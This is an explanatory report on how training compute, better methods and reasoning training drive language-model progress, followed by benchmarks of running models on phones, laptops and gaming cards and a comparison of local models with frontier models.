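In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two NVIDIA GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. Training took five or six days and used 1.2 million labelled images. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

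Networks of this type dated from the 1980s. AlexNet showed how much better they became when they were large and trained on a large dataset. The graphics cards' memory and the training time the team would tolerate limited the network's size, and the team expected faster cards and more images alone to improve the results.

AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about a billion times as much in 2025. That growth doesn't by itself prove that computation caused the progress in between, because AlexNet also depended on new techniques that kept it from memorising its examples, and researchers have improved their methods since. To measure the effect of computation alone, they have to keep the method fixed.

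### Forecasting a large model from small ones

In a scaling experiment, researchers train many small models that differ in size and in the amount of text they learn from. They measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The researchers then fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the loss of a model that is far too expensive to train without such an estimate.

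In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As computation increased, the loss followed a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Ten times as much computation multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), a reduction of about 11%. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold had little effect on the loss.

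A developer with more computation can use it for more parameters or more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for parameters. By their formula, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each when computation increases tenfold. To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4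 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed Gopher.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to measuring models partway through training, which made large models trained for a short time look better than they were. It also notes that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because it costs less to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter.

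### What ten times the computation does to the loss

Hoffmann's team summarised its results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second and third terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little text, respectively. The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285.

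The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times its training compute, divided equally between parameters and text:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.086 | 0.058 |
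| Penalty for too little text | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| **Loss** | **1.92** | **1.85** |

The loss falls by only 3.5%, but the part of it that training can remove falls by about 30%. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 14.7% to 15.7%.

The same formula gives the best balance between parameters and text. Minimising L while holding 6 × N × D fixed gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. When α and β are nearly equal, N and D must grow at nearly the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with both exponents near 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A to produce the 20-to-1 rule.

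The original constants don't satisfy this condition for Chinchilla itself, since the two sides come to 0.029 and 0.040. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the data and got constants for which both sides come to 0.028. With their fit, ten times the computation lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a slightly smaller gain. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check on data recovered from the original graph. The uncertainty it found in the main exponent was more than forty times as wide as DeepMind had reported, but it confirmed that parameters and text should grow together.

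These formulas describe the range of models researchers have tested, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that different settings can produce different slopes. They also predict loss, which users don't care about directly. The same tenfold increase has a much more visible effect on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

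### How researchers measure better methods

The main alternative explanation for AI's progress is that methods improved. Researchers usually measure such an improvement by the computation it saves, so a new method that reaches an old result with a third of the FLOP counts as a threefold gain.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed how well hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They fitted a scaling law in which a given amount of computation achieves more in later years. According to their fit, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the period. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about ten-million-fold over the same years.

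*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models of similar ability, then identifies those that needed less computation than any earlier model in their group. As a second check, it compares later models with an older frontier model that used about the same computation to measure how much ability has improved.

Mertens and colleagues used a regression to estimate the separate effects of computation, release date and developer on a model's score. They estimated that matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much computation. That is roughly 3.4x a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last.

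These are some of the main estimates:

| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.4x |
| Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Four earlier estimates combined | 2.5x, range 1.5x–7.5x |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A 2024 study | 2x–6x |

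Tadepalli combines four estimates, three about training models and one about the cost of running them. Efficiency could improve at different rates for the two.

The size of the savings also depends on the target. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the computation needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of these savings may be only apparent, because a small model's total can leave out the computation used to train the larger model it learned from.

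Newer models tend to be larger, so a statistical fit to past models can also easily attribute gains from size to the passage of time. Correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, according to an analysis cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

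Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. Together they gave a gain of 7.9, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the standard network for text before 2017. The individual gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

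The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Power laws can produce this effect. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is the training compute and b is larger than a. To match a new model trained with C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving grows as C^(b/a − 1). If a and b were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale.

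Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains over an LSTM:

| Change in method | Gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352x |
| From Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6x |
| All together | about 3,360x |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as computation grows. The total is 2.1x a year, which leaves a gap of 6.5x to Ho's estimate. Better data or many small improvements might explain the gap.

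The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the Chinchilla rule would pair 1.3 × 10²² FLOP with a model of about 10 billion. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers. Even so, the estimated 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute budgets is not far from the 60-fold gain that Ho's team had attributed to the transformer using a different method.

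If the finding is right, nobody can cleanly divide the credit between better methods and more computation, because researchers had to invent the transformer and companies had to buy enough chips to benefit from it. By Ho's figures, better methods supplied about 38% of the combined growth from 2012 to 2023, counted in factors of ten. Moving the gains that depend on scale from methods to computation would cut that share to between 4% and 11%, depending on what accounts for the remaining gap.

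The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing computation. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress in methods.

At a small scale, better methods may have mattered less than better hardware. The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade, compared with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the rough doubling of transistor numbers every two years.

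The regression by Mertens and colleagues also attributes most of the best models' performance, 80% to 90%, to training compute. The share rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. They estimate that computation at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. If that is the difference between these two models, GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Such a high figure would probably exaggerate the importance of scale. The regression also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation for every model, so it can wrongly credit computation with gains from methods that save more at larger scales.

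Below the frontier, methods clearly make a large difference. Among models from the same company, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more training compute to match one at the 90th.

### How much computation researchers need to find new methods

Researchers need computation to discover better methods as well as to use them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

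Many of the improvements took little computation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight P100 chips. One RTX 5090, at 40% of its 16-bit speed for training, could do the same amount of arithmetic in under six days. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and don't require training a full model, though some still need a large cluster for testing.

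About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Barnett concludes that hardware limits would probably not slow the discovery of methods dramatically. They would slow it more over time, since the computation in these experiments has grown about 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP.

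His figures could be too low, because published papers rarely include failed experiments, and later tests at full scale can take far more computation than the original work. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully or run them for longer.

Gundlach's results also suggest that a group with little hardware could invent a method whose benefits grow with scale and never find out how good it was. Something similar happened with the balance of parameters and text. Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's give similar results at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested, and the difference becomes large only in bigger models. Researchers may therefore be able to find ideas on cheap hardware but need more computing power to choose between them.

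### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have used more computation outside pretraining, for reinforcement learning and inference. The reinforcement learning often uses problems whose answers a program can check. During inference, a reasoning model that generates ten times as many tokens needs roughly ten times the computation.

The best evidence for the gains comes from pairs of closely related models, one with reasoning training and one without. The scores below are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025 to combine results from nearly 40 benchmarks on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

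| Model without long reasoning | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |

In the first three pairs, the 90% intervals don't overlap. Before reasoning models, frontier models took about a year to gain 6 points. The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison because Alibaba released both models on the same day, while the two Kimi models came out four months apart. Google's early attempt gained little, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee a jump this large.

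DeepSeek also improved DeepSeek-V3 without making it a reasoning model. The March 2025 version scored 137.1, four points more than the original. Better training after pretraining can therefore provide a good part of the gain without long answers.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models is worth about ten times the pretraining compute. The index gives a similar figure. If training compute grew 5x a year and better methods were worth another 3x, frontier models gained about 6 points from a combined 15-fold increase. A tenfold increase would then be worth about 5 points, close to the gains in the first three pairs. However, much of the benefit requires the user to use more compute at inference for every long answer.

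### The faster rise since September 2024

Epoch AI also uses the index to track the frontier over time. It fits one straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A second line runs through 13 reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

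Over the same period, training compute kept growing 5x a year, according to Epoch AI's trend. If pretraining on more chips had remained the main source of progress, and each tenfold increase in compute had kept adding the same amount to the index, the index should have kept rising at its old rate. Its acceleration therefore counts against the simplest version of the view that hardware explains AI's progress.

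Still, the new methods are themselves ways of using more computation. Training totals often leave out much of the reinforcement learning, so the true totals may have grown faster than 5x a year without outsiders noticing. Training totals also exclude inference. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, which gave companies the capacity for longer answers and for the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

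Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, inference computation and written reasoning all increased within the same few months. Their timing therefore can't show which mattered most. Epoch AI tested eight types of curve on four measures of ability. On three of them, a separate line for reasoning models, which showed an immediate jump and then progress two to three times as fast, predicted later results best. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well.

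All three of those measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and progress on it did not accelerate. Progress may therefore have sped up on a narrower range of tasks than a "general" index suggests, although WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

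The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimated that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis used scores from before 2023, which are less reliable.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability, because the size of a step depends on the statistical model. A rise from 150 to 160 could be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 120 to 130.

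Epoch found a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024 in the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. This measure has more natural units, but the same objection applies in part, because people choose and replace test tasks in response to what models can do. Both measures could therefore show an acceleration at about the same time because of how researchers build tests. The gains within pairs of models are better evidence that reasoning training helps, because both models in a pair are tested on the same benchmarks.

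One estimate credits better methods with 46% of the increase in time horizons and computation with the rest. Tadepalli uses this figure but allows a range of 31% to 71%. The contribution of each depends on the other, as the Chinchilla formula shows for language models. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts that the best model trained with about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, as AlexNet was, would have about 60 million parameters and a loss of 3.7. Such a model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 2.4%. Methods a hundred times as efficient would lower the loss to about 2.65, still far above Chinchilla's 1.97.

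## Speed tests of AI models on consumer devices

People run AI models on their own phones and computers to keep their data private, work offline and avoid paying for each answer. A model runs only if it fits in the device's memory. Its speed depends on how fast the device does arithmetic while processing the prompt, and on memory bandwidth while generating the answer. A buyer can use a specification sheet to estimate whether a model will fit and how fast it will run. Speed tests show how close real devices come to those estimates.

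### What fits in memory

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is

memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8 + working space

At 4 bits per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 0.75 GB and a 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, not counting working space. Real files are larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and many keep the most sensitive parameters in more bits. In *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 model files on two Apple computers and a gaming card. One was a 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27.3 billion parameters. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it would take 13.7 GB and fit on a 16 GB gaming card. The real file takes 17.6 GB, or 5.1 bits per parameter, which is too large for that card.

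Most of the working space is a cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the conversation. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, takes up 1.9 GB at 4 bits, and its cache adds another 1.2 GB after 16,384 tokens. Some newer designs need a smaller cache. Google's Gemma 4 12B has four times as many parameters, but its cache is only 0.9 GB at that length because many of its layers use only a short stretch of the preceding text.

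### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, needs about 8 billion FLOP to read each token of a prompt. An RTX 5090 graphics card can do 210 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so it could read at most about 26,000 tokens a second. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reports that three programs running this model on the card read an 8,192-token prompt at 19,000 to 26,000 tokens a second.

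Writing is much slower because the device has to read the active parameters and the cache from memory again for every token:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Qwen3-4B takes up 8 GB when its weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. The graphics card must read all the weights to generate each token, so the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second allows at most 224 tokens per second. The fastest program reached 171 tokens per second, or 76% of that limit.

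The table applies the formula to a small model on the Xiaomi 15, a flagship phone from 2024, and a larger one on the RTX 5090 graphics card. Both models are stored in 4-bit numbers. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the phone's bandwidth and writing speed. The card's writing speed comes from Hardware Corner's *GPU Benchmark Comparison*.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B on a Xiaomi 15 | Qwen3 32B on an RTX 5090 |
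|---|---|---|
| Size by the formula | 0.75 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 60 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| Maximum writing speed | 80 tokens/s | 112 tokens/s |
| Measured writing speed | 54 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s |
| Share of the maximum | 67% | 45% |

The card's share is lower mostly because the simple calculation leaves out some of the data the card has to read. At about 5 bits per parameter, the model takes 20 GB, and in this test the card also had to reread a cache of roughly 4 GB for 16,000 tokens of text. Counting both lowers the maximum to about 75 tokens a second, and the card reached 68% of that. With good software, then, a device can reach two thirds to three quarters of a carefully calculated maximum. A newer model of similar size runs at a similar speed. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, Hessling measured 52 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 with a 5-bit version that used 20 GB.

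Qiu's team ran 14 of the same files on an RTX 5080 and on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip, which provides a good check on both formulas. The RTX 5080 had 2.1 times the laptop's measured bandwidth and generated text 2.2 times as fast. It had 8.5 times the arithmetic speed and processed prompts 7.2 times as fast.

With the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B, the MacBook writes at a comfortable 20 tokens a second but reads at only about 225, so it takes more than a minute to read a 16,000-token document before it starts to answer.

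### One model on four devices

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on four devices (*LLM Inference at the Edge*, published March 2026). Each device generated the same essay 20 times from a 258-token prompt, with one second between runs. The team first let each device settle at room temperature and discarded a warm-up run. Most earlier phone tests had stopped after a few answers, too soon to show the full effect of heat.

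| Device | Peak speed (tokens/s) | Sustained speed (tokens/s) | Power while writing | Battery used in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with RTX 4050, on battery | 139 | 131.7 | 34 W, graphics chip | 12% |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | – | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.5 W, screen off | 7% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H accelerator | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 W | – |

The iPhone slowed sharply after two answers, less than a minute of generating text, and ended 41% below its peak speed. Phones have no fans, so they lower their clock speeds to stay cool enough to hold. The Galaxy lost only 15%, but the team had chosen settings that kept it cool. In earlier runs with other settings, its graphics processor had been forced down to its lowest speed. Desktop cards rarely have this problem. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), an RTX 4060 Ti stayed between 57 and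 65 °C and never slowed down.

The Galaxy's result reflects its software more than its hardware. Cai's team ran the same model on a Xiaomi 14, which has the same Snapdragon chip, and reached 46 tokens a second on the general-purpose processor, nearly four times the Galaxy's peak. The Galaxy also took 91 seconds to read the short prompt, a delay that Tummalapalli's team blames mainly on the program and its settings.

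The Raspberry Pi's power figure is doubtful because it is below the 3.5 watts or so that the same paper gives for the device when idle. The sensor probably missed part of the system. At 3.5 watts, each token would use about 0.5 joules instead of the reported 0.27.

The team tested only one unit of each device, and each device ran different software and generated an essay of a different length, from 564 to 1,789 tokens. The laptop would also have been faster plugged in, because its graphics chip was using less than half its maximum power. The ranking of the four setups is probably right, but the exact ratios between their speeds don't reliably measure differences in the hardware.

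### How much speed and energy people need

All four devices generated text faster than people read. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 4.8 tokens a second and presents a method that uses the spare speed to save energy. Lowering a phone's clock speeds made a 1.5-billion-parameter model run 20% slower but produce 40% more tokens per joule, counting only the energy used by the neural processing unit and memory. The method cut the whole device's energy use by up to 11%. It also slows the phone when necessary to keep its back below 42 °C, the paper's limit for comfort.

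Reading speed is too low a standard for reasoning models and agents, which write a lot before the part a user wants to read. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the reasoning model Qwen3 32B wrote about 5,900 tokens per Sudoku puzzle, while the older Qwen2.5 32B wrote 400 to 500. At the hot iPhone's 24 tokens a second, 5,900 tokens would take about four minutes.

Small devices do not necessarily use less energy per token. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that an RTX 5090 running the 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b used 42 watt-hours per million tokens when handling 32 requests at once. That is 0.15 joules per token, about the same as the Galaxy used for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A home user running one request at a time would use more energy per token, because simultaneous requests share each reading of the parameters.

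### Neural processing units

The speed that phone makers advertise for their neural processing units helps much more with reading a prompt than with writing a response. In their July 2026 study, Cai and colleagues compared the general-purpose processor, graphics processor and neural processing unit in four Android phones with Qualcomm chips. They used five models and five programs, in more than 400 combinations. The phones started cool and had their screens off, so the results show short bursts rather than sustained use.

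These are results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a OnePlus 15:

| Processor and program | Reading (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) | Energy per written token (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processor, llama.cpp | 300 | 56 | 0.10 |
| Graphics processor, llama.cpp | 755 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Neural processing unit, GENIE | 1,464 | 23 | 0.32 |
| Neural processing unit, MLLM, with shortened intermediate results | 967 | 34 | 0.09 |

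With Qualcomm's own program, GENIE, the neural processing unit processed input nearly five times as fast as the general-purpose processor. But it generated output less than half as fast and used more than three times as much energy per output token.

Part of the reason is that the neural processing unit on the Xiaomi 15 read from main memory at about 40 GB per second, compared with 57 to 60 for the other two processors. It also depends on the general-purpose processor to hand it work. Each handover takes 20 to 30 microseconds, and one token needs about 533 operations, so handovers can add more than 10 milliseconds per token. Finally, the programs fix a maximum text length in advance and do the work for that full length even when the conversation is short. Raising the maximum from 16 to 4,096 tokens slowed writing by 20% to 24%.

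The last row of the table is an exception on energy. MLLM shortens the model's intermediate results as well as its parameters, which suits the neural processing unit but makes the model less accurate. The model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 18.1 to 23.0. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the same kind of shortening made the neural processing unit the fastest at writing too, at 16.8 tokens a second against 14.3 on the general-purpose processor, but perplexity again rose, by about 20%.

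Much of the weak performance may come from immature software. On the OnePlus 15's neural processing unit, llama.cpp processed input at only 115 tokens a second, less than a tenth of GENIE's speed, because it did not use the circuits for multiplying matrices. Cai's team also estimates that better power settings would cut GENIE's energy use by 53% but slow its output by 14%.

Zou's team, which includes researchers at Huawei, disagrees with Cai about efficiency and writes that neural processing units use much less energy than graphics processors. It also writes that most commercial systems on phones rely on neural processing units. Both could be right if phone makers' own software is better tuned than the public programs Cai tested. For someone installing a public program today, the best arrangement would be to process the prompt on the neural processing unit and generate the answer on another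 processor.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation saves memory and reduces the bytes a device must read for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that going from 16-bit to 4-bit parameters raises the maximum writing speed fourfold, about as much as bandwidth grew from NVIDIA's A100 to its B200.

The loss of accuracy is small at 4 bits and can be severe at 2. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) measured the perplexity of Qwen3-8B with GPTQ, a common method, and with a newer one called HPTQ:

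| Average bits per parameter | Approximate size | Perplexity, GPTQ | Perplexity, HPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 4.1 | 4.1 GB | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 GB | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 GB | 57.5 | 14.0 |

Reasoning tests show a similar pattern. In *BeyondBench*, Qwen2.5 32B solved 28.7% of Sudoku puzzles at 4 bits and 29.0% at 8 bits, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Below 4 bits, weaker models' scores drop the most. On one benchmark in *BPDQ* (2026), a weak model's score fell from 36% at 4 bits to between 4% and 19% at 3 bits, depending on the method, and to zero at 2 bits. A stronger model's score fell from 70% to between 54% and 65% at 3 bits.

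Shrinking a model usually increases its speed by less than it reduces its size, because the processor has to unpack the shortened numbers before using them. On the MacBook Pro, Qiu and colleagues shrank Qwen3.8-27B from 29 GB to 7.3 GB, but its generation speed rose only from 15 to 24 tokens a second. The 3-bit version already had nearly all of that gain, so shrinking the model further saved memory but hardly any time. In *SPHQuant* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 generated text 2.7 times as fast at about 2 bits per parameter as at 16, although its parameters took up only a seventh of the space.

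Speed also depends on software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested a 4-bit model on NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre card. A program tuned for an older generation of chips lost much of the expected speedup, but one written for the L4's generation recovered most of it.

### Larger models that use few parameters at a time

Mixture-of-experts models suit devices with plenty of memory but limited bandwidth. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 34.7 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion for each token. Its 4-bit file is 22.1 GB, larger than Qwen3.8-27B's 17.6 GB, but on the MacBook Pro it generated text four times as fast, at 81 tokens a second, and processed prompts six times as fast.

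Writing speed should increase eightfold based on the number of bytes read, so the simple formula overestimates the gain for these models. Qiu's adjusted formula still predicted 144 tokens a second, although the team used this model, among others, to fit it.

Consumer devices with enough memory can run even very large models at usable speeds. A Mac Studio with 128 GB ran gpt-oss-120b, a 63 GB file, at 85 tokens a second. The same file failed on the 64 GB MacBook. *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026), a hobbyist's test, reports 214 tokens a second for the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on an RTX 5090.

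Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, introduced in June 2026, has 20 billion parameters, too many to fit in a phone's working memory. Apple therefore keeps them in flash storage, the slower memory that holds a phone's photos and apps, and the model uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. If each parameter took 4 bits, for example, the whole model would take up 10 GB, but the active part would need only 0.5 to 2 GB of working memory.

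An ordinary mixture-of-experts model chooses a new set of experts, the blocks of parameters it switches on and off, for every token. Flash storage is too slow to load new experts that often. At 4 GB per second, for example, loading 2 GB would take half a second, which a user would accept once per request but not for every token. Apple's model therefore chooses its experts when it reads the prompt and changes them only occasionally while it writes. A large share of the active parameters are the same for every request, so the phone has less to load. Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each kind of task.

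Apple has published speech results for the model but not how fast it writes text. Human listeners rated its voice 4.15 out of 5 when it used 1 billion active parameters, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. In dictation, graders preferred the new model's transcripts 44.7% of the time and the old system's 17.6%. Apple employed the listeners and graders, so the results are weaker evidence than an outside test, though the dictation margin was wide. The model runs only on Apple's most capable chips. Other devices get AFM 3 Core, a conventional model with 3 billion parameters.

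### What each class of device can run

For each device, the table gives the largest model that leaves enough working memory and still generates text at a useful speed. Where no test exists, the speed is estimated at two thirds of the maximum, assuming memory bandwidth of 17 GB per second for the cheap phone and 120 GB per second for the ordinary laptop. Prices are approximate and from 2026, except for the high-end laptop, a 2024 model listed at its launch price. The table lists tasks for which the speed is acceptable and doesn't assess the quality of the answers.

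| Device | Price | Largest practical model | Writing speed (tokens/s) | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small board: Raspberry Pi 5 with accelerator | $70 and up, plus accelerator | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 | Summaries and digests prepared in the background |
| Cheap phone, 4 GB | $200 | 1.5 billion | about 15 (estimate) | Rewriting or summarising a short message |
| Flagship phone, 8–12 GB | $1,000–1,200 | 3–4 billion | 25–30, less when hot | Text polishing, translation, occasional questions |
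| Flagship phone, 16 GB | about $1,000 | 7 billion | 12–17, less when hot | The same, with slower but better answers |
| Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | $500 and up | 9 billion | about 14 (estimate) | Chat, drafting, questions about short documents |
| High-end laptop, 64 GB | over $3,000 | 27 billion, or 35 billion as mixture of experts | 20, or 81 | Chat, programming help, documents if the user can wait |
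| Gaming card, 8 GB | $420 | 7 billion | about 57 | Fast chat and drafting |
| Gaming card, 16 GB: RTX 5080 | $2,000 | 27 billion at 3 bits, or 21 billion as mixture of experts | 56, or 230 | Programming help, reasoning, simple agents |
| Gaming card, 32 GB: RTX 5090 | $6,600 | 32 billion, or 35 billion as mixture of experts | 51, or 214 | The same with longer documents, or for several users at once |

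## How far models that run at home trail the best models

The best gaming card can run a model of 30 to 40 billion parameters at a useful speed. Frontier models are much larger and run in data centres, so the models people run at home are less capable. Researchers often express the difference as a lag, which is how much earlier a frontier model first reached the home model's score on a benchmark.

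Epoch AI did this for models that fit on a single top gaming card. It assumed that a parameter takes 0.54 bytes in a typical 4-bit file, and it set aside about 9 GB for software and for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation. That leaves room for about 28 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one line through the record scores of models within these limits, another through the record scores of all models, and measured the average time between the lines:

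| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Results from several benchmarks combined | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

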